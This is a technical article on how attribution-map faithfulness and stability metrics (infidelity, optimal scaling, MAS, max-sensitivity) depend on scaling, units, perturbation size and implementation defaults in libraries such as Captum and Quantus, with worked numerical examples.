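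Optimal scaling also gives a map and its negative the same score. The map (−3, −1) has the wrong sign for both pixels, so a reader would conclude that both count against the class. But multiplying it by $\beta = -1$ gives the exact map, so its score is 0. Requiring $\beta \geq 0$ fixes this. The best multiplier for (−3, −1) is then 0, and the map scores 5, like the blank map.

Scaling the map also leaves the score dependent on the units of the output, since $D$ is an average of squared changes in the output. Doubling all of a network's logits would quadruple every scaled score without changing $\rho$. Yeh and colleagues' Square map scored 0.04 on ImageNet and 2.27 on CIFAR-10, but these numbers don't show that it describes the ImageNet network better. The same problem affects averages within one dataset, where an image with $D = 100$ has as much influence as a hundred images with $D = 1$.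 Dividing each score by its $D$ gives $1 - \rho^2$, the share of the squared drop that the map leaves unexplained. In the example, this is 0.64 for the wrongly ordered map and 0.2 for the constant one.

Fixed thresholds don't account for this. CrucibleXAI, a small explanation package, labels raw infidelity below 0.02 "Excellent fidelity" and anything above 0.20 very poor. Suppose the output is a probability and no perturbation changes it by more than 0.1. Then $D$ is at most 0.01, so a blank map is labeled "Excellent fidelity".

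### What papers and software compute

Two papers and two widely used libraries differ on whether to scale at all:

| | Perturbation | Samples per score | Scaling of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | noisy baseline or removed squares | 1,000 | $\beta$ |
| Gevaert and colleagues | noisy baseline or removed squares | 1,000 | $\beta$ |
| Captum (defaults) | supplied by the user | 10 | none; $\beta$ is optional |
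| Quantus (defaults) | black 4 × 4 squares | 10 | none; division by the maximum is optional |

Yeh and colleagues mention optimal scaling only in an appendix, as a way to compare methods fairly. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) includes $\beta$ in the definition of infidelity and uses logits as the output. Neither paper's formula restricts the sign of $\beta$.

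Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch models, computes $\beta$ with the same formula when its `normalize` option is on, and it also allows negative values. According to Captum's *Metrics* page, the official code for Yeh and colleagues' paper contains the same normalisation, but Captum leaves it off by default. A user who compares Captum's default score with the published tables is therefore comparing a raw score with scaled ones. The benchmarking library attribench applies $\beta$ and sets it to 0 for a blank map, which gives that map the ceiling score $D$.

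Captum's default of ten perturbations is also too few for a reliable score. The standard error is about 4.5% with 1,000 perturbations and about 45% with ten. Optimal scaling biases the score downward, because the code estimates $\beta$ from the same perturbations it scores. With one perturbation, $\beta$ makes the prediction exact, so every map that predicts any change scores 0. With $N$ perturbations, a map whose predictions are random noise scores about $D(1 - 1/N)$ on average, which is 10% below the ceiling for ten perturbations and 0.1% below it for 1,000.

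A test of completeness has only one perturbation, so optimal scaling would make the test useless by multiplying the map by whatever constant gives the correct total.

One constant also can't correct an error that differs from pixel to pixel. Captum has a setting for whether a map contains rates or contributions. For rates, it multiplies each value by the change in the pixel. For contributions, it first divides that change by the distance between the pixel and the baseline, so that a removed pixel counts as 1. The earlier classifier $S(x) = x_1 + 10\,x_2$ at $(0.9, 0.05)$ has the gradient (1, 10), which predicts every change exactly. If the gradient is scored as contributions and pixels are removed one at a time, the predicted drops are 1 and 10, while the true drops are 0.9 and 0.5. Even after optimal scaling, the infidelity is 0.36 out of a possible 0.53.

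Captum's stability metric divides the change in a map by the magnitude of the original map, whereas Yeh and colleagues scale both maps to length 1 before subtracting them. If a small change in the image doubles every value in the map, Captum's metric registers a change and theirs doesn't.

### Dividing by the maximum or by the root mean square

Quantus, a library of metrics for explanations, lists no option for $\beta$ in its version of infidelity. It can normalise the map on its own, without looking at the model's output. The default function divides every value by the largest absolute value in the map. Quantus also offers a function that brings values into the range from −1 to 1, and another that divides by the root mean square:

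$$\Phi_i \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\Phi_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\Phi_j^2}}$$

According to the documentation, this last function comes from *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder et al., 2022). It makes the average squared value equal to 1 but sets no upper limit on any single value. It is meant to make distances between maps from different methods comparable, and the documentation advises against using it for display.

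One extreme pixel affects division by the maximum much more than division by the root mean square. Suppose that a map has 10,000 pixels, all with the value 1, and that a numerical glitch raises one of them to 100. Dividing by the maximum shrinks the other 9,999 values to 0.01. The root mean square rises only from 1 to 1.41, so dividing by it leaves the others at 0.71. But if the glitch raises the pixel to 1,000, the root mean square is about 10, and dividing by it shrinks the other values to about 0.1.

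The effect on $\beta$ depends on which perturbations the test uses. If they remove one pixel at a time, $A$ is proportional to the mean square of the map, and the glitch has the same effect as it does on the root mean square. If they remove 10 by 10 squares from this 100 by 100 image, only about 1% of the squares cover the extreme pixel. Most predictions stay at 100 and the rest rise to 199, so the glitch that sets this pixel to 100 raises $A$ by only a few per cent.

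Neither function can replace $\beta$ in infidelity, because neither brings the map into the units of the output. The two-pixel example has these scores after each kind of division:

| Map | Divided by the maximum | Divided by the root mean square | Multiplied by $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) or (30, 10) | 2.22 | 1.53 | 0 |
| (1, 3) | 3.56 | 3.32 | 3.2 |
| (1, 1) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1 |

Both functions give (3, 1) and (30, 10) the same score, which for (30, 10) is better than the raw score. But after division by the maximum, the exact map scores worse than the constant one, because the division turns (3, 1) into (1, ⅓), which predicts drops far smaller than the true ones.

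Dividing the maps by their root mean square puts them in the right order here, and it does so whenever the perturbations change all pixels independently and by the same average amount, as plain Gaussian noise does. $A$ is then the same for every map with a root mean square of 1, so the score depends only on $B$ and the maps are in order of $\rho$. This also keeps the sign of $\rho$, which optimal scaling loses. Removing squares changes neighbouring pixels together, so $A$ depends on where the large values lie, and the maps may no longer be in order of $\rho$.

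A Quantus tutorial warns that, for several faithfulness metrics, normalising a map or taking absolute values "may destroy or skew information". Dividing the whole map by a positive number doesn't affect some of these metrics, such as those that remove pixels in order of importance or compute a correlation. Taking absolute values can change their results, because it moves strongly negative pixels to the top of the ranking.

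### Metrics that use only the order of the pixels

Deletion and insertion don't depend on scale because they use only the ranking of the map's values, which stays the same if we multiply the map by a positive number, cube its values or add a constant to all of them. A map and its negative can get different scores, because changing the sign reverses the ranking.

However, tests that use only the ranking of the pixels can't distinguish (3, 1) from (3, 2.9), even though the first pixel contributes three times as much as the second. Some versions use only a small part of the ranking. Gevaert and colleagues stop their deletion test after removing at most 15% of the pixels, so that the images stay reasonably close to natural ones. Their test therefore evaluates only the top of the map, or only the bottom if it removes the least important pixels first.

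Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, regard infidelity's sensitivity to scale as a defect. They argue that a map's meaning lies in the ratios between its pixel values, so a metric's score should stay the same when the map is multiplied by a constant, which preserves those ratios, but change when a constant is added, which alters them. They prove that adding a constant doesn't change the scores from Petsiuk and colleagues' deletion and insertion tests or from the Performance Information Curves, a related family of insertion tests.

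Their own metric, Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), adds a penalty to insertion and deletion. For insertion, it sorts the pixels by the absolute value of their attributions and adds them to a blurred image in $N$ steps. After step $k$ it compares two numbers. One is the model response $R_k$, the class probability after a rescaling that makes it rise steadily from 0 to 1. The other is the share $W_k$ of the map's total magnitude that belongs to the pixels added so far:

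$$W_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} |\Phi_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Phi_i|}, \qquad \text{penalty}_k = |R_k - W_k|$$

The insertion score is the average response minus the average penalty. For deletion, both curves fall from 1 to 0, and the metric adds the penalty because a lower deletion score is better. Walker and colleagues also recommend reporting the insertion score minus the deletion score to balance the biases of the two tests.

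Since $W_k$ is a share, a constant multiplier cancels out. In the two-pixel model, adding the first pixel to a black image raises the output from 0 to 3, and the final output is 4, so the response is 0.75 (using the linear output in place of a probability). The maps (3, 1) and (30, 10) both give the first pixel a share of 0.75, so neither has a penalty. Adding 10 to each value of (3, 1) gives (13, 11), which lowers the first pixel's share to 0.54 and raises the penalty to 0.21.

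Infidelity with optimal scaling meets the same two requirements, since it ignores the multiplier and gives (13, 11) a score of 0.69 instead of 0. Walker and colleagues compare MAS only with the deletion, insertion and Performance Information Curve tests, so their results show an advantage over metrics based on order, not over infidelity. MAS and optimal scaling also share the weakness of giving a map and its negative the same score. MAS does this because it uses absolute values for both the order and the shares.

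Their experiments use a ResNet-101 and a vision transformer (ViT), on ImageNet and on RESISC45, a set of aerial and satellite scenes. Each cell in the table gives two insertion-minus-deletion scores, the first from Petsiuk and colleagues' tests and the second from MAS.

| Network and dataset | Response to an added constant | Response to added noise | Consistency across images | Agreement when the baseline changes to random values |
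|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 0 / 22.02 | 8.94 / 13.32 | 0.657 / 0.715 | 0.600 / 0.660 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 0 / 20.67 | 2.28 / 6.86 | 0.448 / 0.650 | 0.537 / 0.606 |
| ResNet-101, RESISC45 | 0 / 25.25 | 1.80 / 12.25 | 0.071 / 0.237 | 0.131 / 0.296 |
| ViT, RESISC45 | 0 / 27.31 | 2.68 / 16.12 | 0.162 / 0.387 | 0.267 / 0.430 |

The first two columns measure how far a metric's curve moves when Walker and colleagues add either a constant (5 to 50% of the map's maximum) or a small amount of noise to the map. The older tests score zero by definition, and a metric that includes the map's values will necessarily respond to these changes. These columns confirm that MAS works as designed, but they aren't evidence that it ranks maps more accurately.

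For the third column, Walker and colleagues had each metric rank three maps on 5,000 images and measured how consistent the ranking was (1 would mean it never changed). MAS is more consistent in all four settings, though 0.237 is still low. On ImageNet with the ResNet, MAS usually ranks Guided Backpropagation first, a variant of Integrated Gradients second and the gradient last. This is uncomfortable because Guided Backpropagation has been proven to essentially reconstruct part of the input. A metric that only rewarded concentrated maps would rank the three just as consistently, even if it never ran the network.

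MAS tends to reward maps whose values are concentrated in few pixels, because insertion often restores the class probability after a small share of the pixels. In Walker and colleagues' example, a photograph of a warplane, the variant of Integrated Gradients has a slightly better average response than Guided Backpropagation (0.992 against 0.975). But its values are more spread out, so its penalty is larger (0.183 against 0.067) and its final score is lower (0.809 against 0.908). They consider this the right outcome because the Guided Backpropagation map is sharper, but that is a judgement about how the map looks and doesn't establish that the scattered values are wrong.

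The penalty can mislead when a photograph contains two dogs, either of which is enough for the class "dog". The Shapley values are (½, ½). Adding one dog raises the response to 1, but its share of the map is only ½, so the insertion penalty is ½. The map (1, 0), which assigns nothing to the second dog, has no insertion penalty. In the deletion test, the even split has the lower penalty, ½ against 1. The two penalties add up to 1 for both maps, so MAS, which combines the tests, doesn't distinguish between them.

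The fourth column compares the original ranking with one that uses random values as the baseline. The two rankings agree more often under MAS in every setting, including those where the new baseline is the dataset's mean. MAS has part of this advantage by construction, because the share $W_k$ doesn't depend on the baseline.

### When the magnitude is information

Whether to ignore a map's overall scale depends on the method. RISE, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation don't define how large their values should be relative to changes in the output. Optimal scaling is the fair choice for them, because a raw score would penalise them for a constant that nobody interprets. But Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and occlusion are supposed to give changes in the output, so a map from one of these methods is wrong if its values are ten times too large.

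For the study-room classifier of Deng and colleagues, when we remove every combination of objects equally often, optimal scaling lowers the infidelity of occlusion from 4.00 to 0.75, but that of the Shapley values only from 0.95 to 0.63. Scaling hides most of occlusion's penalty for counting the joint effect three times, because shrinking the whole occlusion map to 68% of its size makes up for most of the excess.

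For maps with defined units, it is therefore better to report the raw score, the scaled score and $\beta$ together. A $\beta$ of 0.68 means that the map overstates the effects. The variation in $\beta$ between images is also worth reporting, because Captum and Gevaert and colleagues both calculate $\beta$ separately for each image. A method whose values are twice the right size on one photograph and half the right size on the next can still get a perfect scaled score on both, but a comparison of the two maps would be off by a factor of four.

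## How do pixel units, output units and perturbation size change the result?

Optimal scaling corrects a map whose values are all wrong by the same factor. It doesn't correct for differences between experiments in pixel encoding, choice of output or perturbation size. Two papers can therefore report very different infidelity scores for the same method on the same network.

### Rescaling and shifting the pixels

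Suppose we store every pixel as $u_i = s\,x_i$ and adjust the first layer of the network so that its outputs stay the same. The new network computes $g(u) = f(u/s)$, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial u_i} = \frac{1}{s}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}, \qquad u_i\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial u_i} = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Only the gradient changes with $s$. Gradient times input stays the same, and so does Integrated Gradients if we rescale the baseline along with the image. The gradient's infidelity also stays the same if we rescale the perturbations.

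ImageNet networks usually receive standardised pixels. The software subtracts each colour channel's average and divides by its standard deviation, which is about 0.225 for pixels between 0 and 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 is therefore about five of the 256 brightness levels if we add it before this step, but only about one if we add it afterwards.

Adding a constant to every pixel does not change the gradient, but it can change any map that uses the pixel's value or a baseline. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) showed this in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* with two networks for MNIST digits. The first had three layers of 1,024 ReLU units and took pixels from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The second took the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so black was −1 and white was 0. The networks differed only in the biases of the first layer. Replacing each bias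 $b$ with $b - w^T m$ exactly cancels a shift of $m$, so the two networks gave identical outputs for every digit, with an accuracy of 98.3%.

The gradient and Guided Backpropagation each produced the same maps for both networks. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero produced different maps for the two networks. Integrated Gradients gave matching maps when the baseline was the darkest pixel value in the data, which moved from 0 to −1 along with the images.

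A linear model with two pixels shows what happened. Let $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$, with the first pixel white and the second black, so $x = (1, 0)$. Gradient times input gives (3, 0). After the shift, the same image is (0, −1) and the gradient is still (3, 1), so the product is (0, −1). Zero now means white, so this second map gives contributions relative to a white image, while the first gives them relative to a black one. Turning the first pixel white changes nothing, and turning the second white raises the score by 1. Both maps are correct, but a user who wanted to compare the image with black would misread the second.

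Kindermans and colleagues then added a checkered pattern to the images instead of a single constant. After this shift, no uniform image corresponds to black, and the pattern appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps for every baseline they tried. They conclude that the reliability of such methods depends on the baseline and on the kind of shift. However, Integrated Gradients depends only on the difference between image and baseline and on the network's outputs along the line between them. Adding the same pattern to the baseline changes neither, so the map stays the same. The experiment therefore mainly shows the risk of choosing the baseline by a fixed rule such as "all zeros".

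The warning also applies to metrics that remove pixels by setting them to zero. This turns the pixels black in unprocessed photographs but gives them the average colour in standardised ones.

### Logits, probabilities and temperature

For two classes, the probability of the first depends only on the difference between the logits, $\delta = S_1 - S_2$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla p = p\,(1 - p)\,\nabla \delta$$

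The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.000999 at $p = 0.999$, about 250 times smaller. The formula holds for any number of classes if $\delta$ is the log-odds of the class against all the others, as Martino and Tschiatschek derive in *FRInGe* (2026):

$$\delta_c = S_c - \log \sum_{k \neq c} e^{S_k}$$

Within one image, the factor multiplies every pixel equally, so the heatmap looks the same. It matters when we average scores over images. Infidelity squares the error, so for small perturbations the same error in the log-odds counts about 63,000 times more at $p = 0.5$ than at $p = 0.999$. If 90 images have $p = 0.999$ and 10 have $p = 0.5$, all with equal errors in the log-odds, the 10 uncertain images contribute more than 99.9% of the average infidelity of the probability.

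Larger perturbations weaken this effect, because removing the main object can lower the probability from 0.999 to nearly 0. Logits don't saturate, but the images whose logits change most still dominate the average. Dividing each image's score by its $D$ evens out the weights in both cases, but gives full weight to images whose output hardly changes.

Temperature changes these weights without changing the predicted class. Developers sometimes divide all logits by a constant $T$, the temperature, before softmax to make a network's confidence match its accuracy. For $T > 1$, the probabilities become less extreme. At $T = 2$, a two-class probability of 0.999 falls to 0.969, and its gradient becomes about 15 times larger. At $p = 0.5$, the gradient is halved. The gradient's infidelity is $T^2$ times smaller on the divided logits than on the original ones.

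The choice of output also affects which methods do well. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods in the Grad-CAM family tend to do better when they explain probabilities, while methods that integrate gradients do better with logits. The results of gradient methods fluctuated between the two. Comparing all methods on the same output may therefore favour some of them.

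### Adding one function to every logit

Logits have another problem, which Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, state in a few lines. Add the same function $g(x)$ to the logit of every class. Softmax cancels it:

$$\frac{e^{S_c(x) + g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x) + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}}$$

Adding the same function $g$ of the image to every logit does not change the probabilities for any image, the training loss or the loss gradient. But it changes the gradient of each logit from $\nabla S_c$ to $\nabla S_c + \nabla g$, and $g$ can be any function.

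For example, let class A have the logit $3x_1 + x_2$ and class B the logit 0. Adding $10x_2$ to both logits leaves every probability unchanged, but it changes the gradient map for A from (3, 1) to (3, 11), which reverses the ranking of the pixels. Infidelity computed on the logit does not detect this reversal. It is 0 for both maps because the logits are linear, so each gradient predicts the changes in its own logit exactly.

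*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) applies the idea to VGG19, a standard ImageNet network. Adding the same term to all the logits strongly distorted the heatmaps for logits but left those for probabilities unchanged. Further training wouldn't remove the term, because the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits add up to zero, so no error signal reaches a connection that feeds all the logits equally.

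Even when nobody adds such a term, ordinary training doesn't determine the shared part of the logits, so Srinivas and Fleuret ask why logit gradients usually look sensible. They hypothesize that the logits also act as a rough model of how likely an image is for each class, and that gradients look structured when this implicit model resembles the real distribution of images. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in a hundred classes, to make the resemblance stronger or weaker. The gradient maps were better when it was stronger and worse when it was weaker. A logit gradient may therefore partly describe what images of a class look like, as well as how the network tells the classes apart.

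They advise scoring pixel-removal tests by the change in probability or accuracy, never by the logit. This removes the effect of the shared function $g$ but brings back the factor $p(1-p)$. The log-odds $\delta_c$ avoid both problems, because $g$ cancels and they don't saturate. However, when one rival class has a much higher logit than the other rivals, $\delta_c$ is close to the difference between the logits of class $c$ and that rival, so the gradient map mostly describes what separates those two classes.

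### FRInGe, a reference defined by probabilities

If "all zeros" can mean black, white or grey, one alternative is to define the absence of information by the network's output. FRInGe, Martino and Tschiatschek's variant of Integrated Gradients, does this by using the uniform prediction as its reference, in which each of $C$ classes has probability $1/C$.

FRInGe follows a path from the model's prediction for the original image to the uniform prediction. The square roots of the class probabilities form a vector of length 1, so every prediction is a point on a sphere, and the shortest path to the uniform prediction is an arc. FRInGe places waypoints along this arc and changes the image's pixels in small steps so that the predictions approximately follow them. At each step it multiplies the gradient of the class logit by the change in each pixel. The attribution map is the sum of these products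 over all steps, with the sign reversed.

Adding $g$ to all logits wouldn't change the route, which depends only on probabilities, but it would change the logit gradients that the map sums along that route. Martino and Tschiatschek also acknowledge that the steps depend on how the input is encoded, since they limit how far the pixels may move and favour smooth changes to the image. The route often ends before reaching the uniform prediction, and the attributions then explain the difference from where it actually ended.

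An evaluation on six ImageNet networks compared FRInGe with ten other methods. FRInGe's clearest advantage was on the insertion version of MAS, a metric from Walker and colleagues, where it had the highest average on five networks. On ResNet-18 it scored 0.597, against 0.443 for Integrated Gradients. The spherical geometry probably isn't the main reason. Without the smoothness terms, the version with this geometry scored 0.399, slightly below the 0.414 of a simpler version without it, and the order was the same on all six networks. No network-wide comparison includes a version with both smoothness terms but without the geometry, so it is unclear how much the geometry contributes. FRInGe is also slow, taking 55 seconds per image on ResNet-18, compared with 3 seconds for Integrated Gradients with 300 steps.

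### How infidelity grows with the perturbation

A gradient describes the network exactly only for infinitely small changes, so its error grows with the perturbation. Take a single pixel and the function $f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2} a x^2$, where the curvature $a$ is the rate at which the gradient changes. The gradient at $x$ is $ax$. If noise lowers the pixel by $I$, the true drop in the output is

$$f(x) - f(x - I) = a x I - \tfrac{1}{2} a I^2$$

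The gradient predicts $axI$, so its error is $\tfrac{1}{2} a I^2$. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $I^4$ is $3\sigma^4$, and the infidelity is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{4} a^2 I^4\Big] = \tfrac{3}{4}\, a^2 \sigma^4$$

Doubling $\sigma$ multiplies it by 16. Optimal scaling doesn't help, because the gradient already has the lowest possible infidelity here. Any other value $\phi$ in the map adds a second error:

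$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \sigma^2 (\phi - a x)^2 + \tfrac{3}{4}\, a^2 \sigma^4$$

The error from a wrong value grows with $\sigma^2$, while the error from curvature grows with $\sigma^4$ and is the same for every map. The table shows the effect for $a = 1$ and $x = 1$, without optimal scaling.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Correct map (1) | Map half the right size (0.5) | Blank map ($D$) | Share of $D$ that the correct map leaves unexplained |
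|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000075 | 0.0026 | 0.010 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.0012 | 0.011 | 0.041 | 2.9% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.75 | 43% |

The wrong map scores 34 times worse than the correct one with weak noise but only a third worse with strong noise, because curvature then causes most of the error in both. A test with large perturbations can therefore give good and bad maps similar scores, even though all the scores are high.

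Yeh and colleagues generalise the calculation to whole images in an appendix. Let $L$ be the largest curvature in any direction, as measured by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, anywhere the perturbations can reach. They show that the lowest infidelity satisfies

$$\mathrm{INFD} \leq \frac{L^2}{2}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\|I\|^4\big]$$

where $\|I\|$ is the length of the perturbation, the square root of its summed squares. The argument is the same as for one pixel. The gradient's error is at most $\tfrac{1}{2} L \|I\|^2$, and squaring this would even give $L^2/4$ in place of $L^2/2$. Doubling every perturbation again multiplies the bound by 16.

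The bound predicts how fast infidelity grows with perturbation size much better than it predicts the infidelity itself. For Gaussian noise on $d$ pixel values, $\mathbb{E}[\|I\|^4]$ is $d(d+2)\sigma^4$, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has $d = 150{,}528$. If the network curves in only one direction, its true infidelity is $\tfrac{3}{4} L^2 \sigma^4$, which also grows as $\sigma^4$ but is about 15 billion times smaller than the bound.

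ReLU networks also violate the assumption, because they are linear between kinks and have no second derivative at a kink. For a single ReLU just above its kink, the gradient is right for every increase in the input and wrong for nearly every decrease. The gradient's infidelity is about $\sigma^2/2$, so doubling $\sigma$ multiplies it by 4, rather than by the factor of 16 that applies to smooth functions and small noise.

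An experiment by Yeh and colleagues seems to support the link between curvature and infidelity, but it has another possible explanation. They trained an MNIST network on images altered to fool it, which tends to reduce curvature. Under square removal, the infidelity of gradient times input fell from 2.42 for an ordinary network to 0.36 for this one, that of KernelSHAP from 1.20 to 0.14, and that of the optimal Square map from 0.46 to 0.06. All three fell by a factor of 7 to 9, which is what we would expect if the output simply changes less when squares are removed. Reporting $D$ would separate the two explanations.

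### Removed squares and faint noise

Published experiments perturb images in very different ways. On ImageNet, Yeh and colleagues blanked out squares of 10 to 30 pixels, while Martino and Tschiatschek added Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.02$ to the whole image and drew 50 samples per score. The next table compares these perturbations for a mid-grey photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and blanked-out pixels set to black.

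| Perturbation | Pixels changed | Typical change per value | Length $\lVert I \rVert$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 square | 0.2% | 0.5 | 8.7 |
| 30 × 30 square | 1.8% | 0.5 | 26 |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.02$ | 100% | 0.02 | 7.8 |

The noise and the small square have nearly the same length, but a person would hardly notice the noise, while the square can hide a dog's eye. Length alone therefore doesn't determine how large a perturbation is for the network.

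Most of the maps that Martino and Tschiatschek tested contain contributions, yet their formula multiplies each value by the noise, as if it were a rate. Some of their infidelity scores are:

| Method | ResNet-18 | Inception-v3 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRInGe | 0.058 | 0.020 | 0.343 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.057 | 0.021 | 0.342 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.104 | 0.032 | 0.419 |
| Geodesic Integrated Gradients | 3,810 | 4,760 | 4,270 |

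For this kind of noise, the average squared prediction of a map is $\sigma^2$ times its summed squares. A map with very small values predicts almost no change and scores close to $D$, like a blank map. This probably explains why FRInGe and several other methods have such similar scores on each network. Geodesic Integrated Gradients, which follows a curved path through the space of images, must produce maps with very large values. A score of 3,810 corresponds to a map length of about 3,100. Optimal scaling would have brought the score down to $D$ or below. Martino and Tschiatschek caution that the intervals overlap for many methods, so the order isn't clear evidence.

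The differences between the columns are little evidence about the maps either. FRInGe's score is 17 times higher on VGG-19 than on Inception-v3, and SmoothGrad's is higher by about the same factor, which suggests that VGG-19's logits react more to the noise.

These units also affected how Martino and Tschiatschek tuned FRInGe. They chose its settings with a combined score that includes $e^{-2\,\mathrm{INFD}}$, which is 0.89 for an infidelity of 0.058. Doubling all the logits would double the map and quadruple the infidelity. This would lower the term to 0.63, even though the network would still predict the same classes.

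### Patch size and map resolution

Perturbations also have a spatial scale, and so do maps. Suppose that four neighbouring pixels contribute 4, 0, 0 and 0 to a score. A fine map gives exactly these values, while a coarse map spreads the total evenly as (1, 1, 1, 1). The fine map always has an infidelity of 0, but the coarse map's score depends on how many neighbours disappear together:

| What the test removes | Infidelity of the coarse map | $D$ | Share unexplained |
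|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 3 | 4 | 75% |
| The left or the right pair | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| All four pixels | 0 | 16 | 0% |

When the patches are as large as the blocks of the map, the test no longer detects that the map is coarse. A 14 by 14 Grad-CAM map of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph has cells 16 pixels wide, which is within the range of Yeh and colleagues' squares. Removing such squares hardly penalises Grad-CAM for its low resolution, whereas removing single pixels would, because neighbouring pixels in the enlarged map have almost the same value.

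Enlarging a map can also make its units wrong. LIME and KernelSHAP give one contribution per region, and software usually copies this number to every pixel in the region for display. If we then add up the pixels to predict the effect of removing a region, a contribution of 2 becomes 200 for a region of 100 pixels and 800 for a region of 400 pixels. No single constant corrects both, so we have to divide each contribution by the number of pixels in its region before scoring the map.

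Blur Integrated Gradients, which Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan introduced in *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020), builds spatial scale into the method itself. Instead of brightening the image from black, its path starts with a heavily blurred copy and gradually sharpens it. Let $x^{(\alpha)}$ be the image after a Gaussian blur with a width of $\alpha$ pixels. The attribution of pixel $i$ is

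$$A_i(x) = -\int_0^{\alpha_{\max}} \frac{\partial S_c\big(x^{(\alpha)}\big)}{\partial x_i}\; \frac{\partial x_i^{(\alpha)}}{\partial \alpha}\; d\alpha$$

The minus sign is there because the blur decreases along the path. The method is complete, with the blurred image as its baseline.

A pixel receives attribution only if sharpening the image changes its value. A black ball on a white background can therefore appear in the map, whereas Integrated Gradients with a black baseline always gives it zero. Blurring doesn't change the middle of a large uniform area. In Martino and Tschiatschek's experiments the path starts at a blur width of 10 pixels, so pixels more than about 30 pixels from any edge get almost no attribution, even if the network depends on the colour of a clear sky. A wider blur would reach them, so the maximum width is a choice of baseline, just as black or grey is.

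Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, describe the path as a choice of the resolution at which one queries the model. In their measurements, averaged over 100 ImageNet photographs, Blur Integrated Gradients accumulated most of its attribution early in the path, while the image was still very blurry. Much of the content of its maps comes from the network's response to coarse shapes, even if the maps have fine outlines. The method did very well in their insertion and deletion tests, which replace pixels with blurred ones, much as the method's own path does. On the Sensitivity-n test of Ancona and colleagues, however, its average correlation for a ResNet-50 was only 0.003, compared with 0.020 for ordinary Integrated Gradients.

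## Why can a tiny change in the image change the whole map?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, searched for small changes to a photograph that would alter its gradient map as much as possible. One search found an image that a person could hardly distinguish from the original. A ResNet classified both as a bull mastiff, with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the two maps looked very different. Either the gradient describes the network unreliably, or the network responds to different pixels in two images that look the same.

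### Measuring the change

For an image $x$ and a radius $r$, Yeh and colleagues define the max-sensitivity of a map $\Phi$ as

$$\max_{\|y - x\| \leq r} \|\Phi(y) - \Phi(x)\|$$

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola divide the change in the map by the change in the image, which gives the local Lipschitz ratio:

$$\max_{\|y - x\| \leq r} \frac{\|\Phi(y) - \Phi(x)\|}{\|y - x\|}$$

Max-sensitivity is never more than $r$ times this ratio. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, use relative changes instead. Their relative input stability is

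$$\max_{y} \frac{\big\|\, (\Phi(x) - \Phi(y)) \,/\, \Phi(x) \,\big\|}{\max\big(\big\|\, (x - y) \,/\, x \,\big\|,\; \epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

Division inside the norms is pixel by pixel, $\epsilon_{\min}$ is a small positive constant, and $y$ ranges only over images with the same predicted class as the original image. Relative representation stability has the same numerator but divides by the relative change in a hidden layer of the network. Relative output stability divides by the absolute change in the logits. Despite the names, a high value means an unstable map.

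These measures respond differently to a change of units. In the table, the last two columns are for a gradient map, and the radius grows with the pixel values.

| Measure | Map × 10 | All logits × 2 | Pixels from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-sensitivity, raw map | × 10 | × 2 | ÷ 255 |
| Max-sensitivity, map of length 1 | same | same | same |
| Lipschitz ratio, raw map | × 10 | × 2 | ÷ 65,025 |
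| Relative input stability | same | same | same |
| Relative representation stability | same | same | same |
| Relative output stability | same | ÷ 2 | same |

Yeh and colleagues first scale each map to length 1, because otherwise a method with large values would look unstable simply because of its units. One of their appendix tables seems to omit this step for some methods. It lists a max-sensitivity of 2.32 for gradient times input on MNIST, above the limit of 2 for maps of length 1. KernelSHAP and the Square map have the same scores there as in the main results (0.35 and 0.24), so the table's rows aren't comparable.

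Scaling may also affect which methods look stable. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used raw maps, found LIME especially unstable on MNIST, and concluded that methods which perturb the image are less stable than gradient methods. Yeh and colleagues used maps scaled to length 1 and found the opposite order on the same dataset, with KernelSHAP scoring 0.35 and gradient times input 0.56, where lower is more stable. The studies used different networks and search procedures, so scale is only one possible reason. Another is LIME's random sampling. If two runs on the same image give different maps, the Lipschitz ratio can grow without limit as the compared images get closer, because it divides the difference between the maps by the distance between the images.

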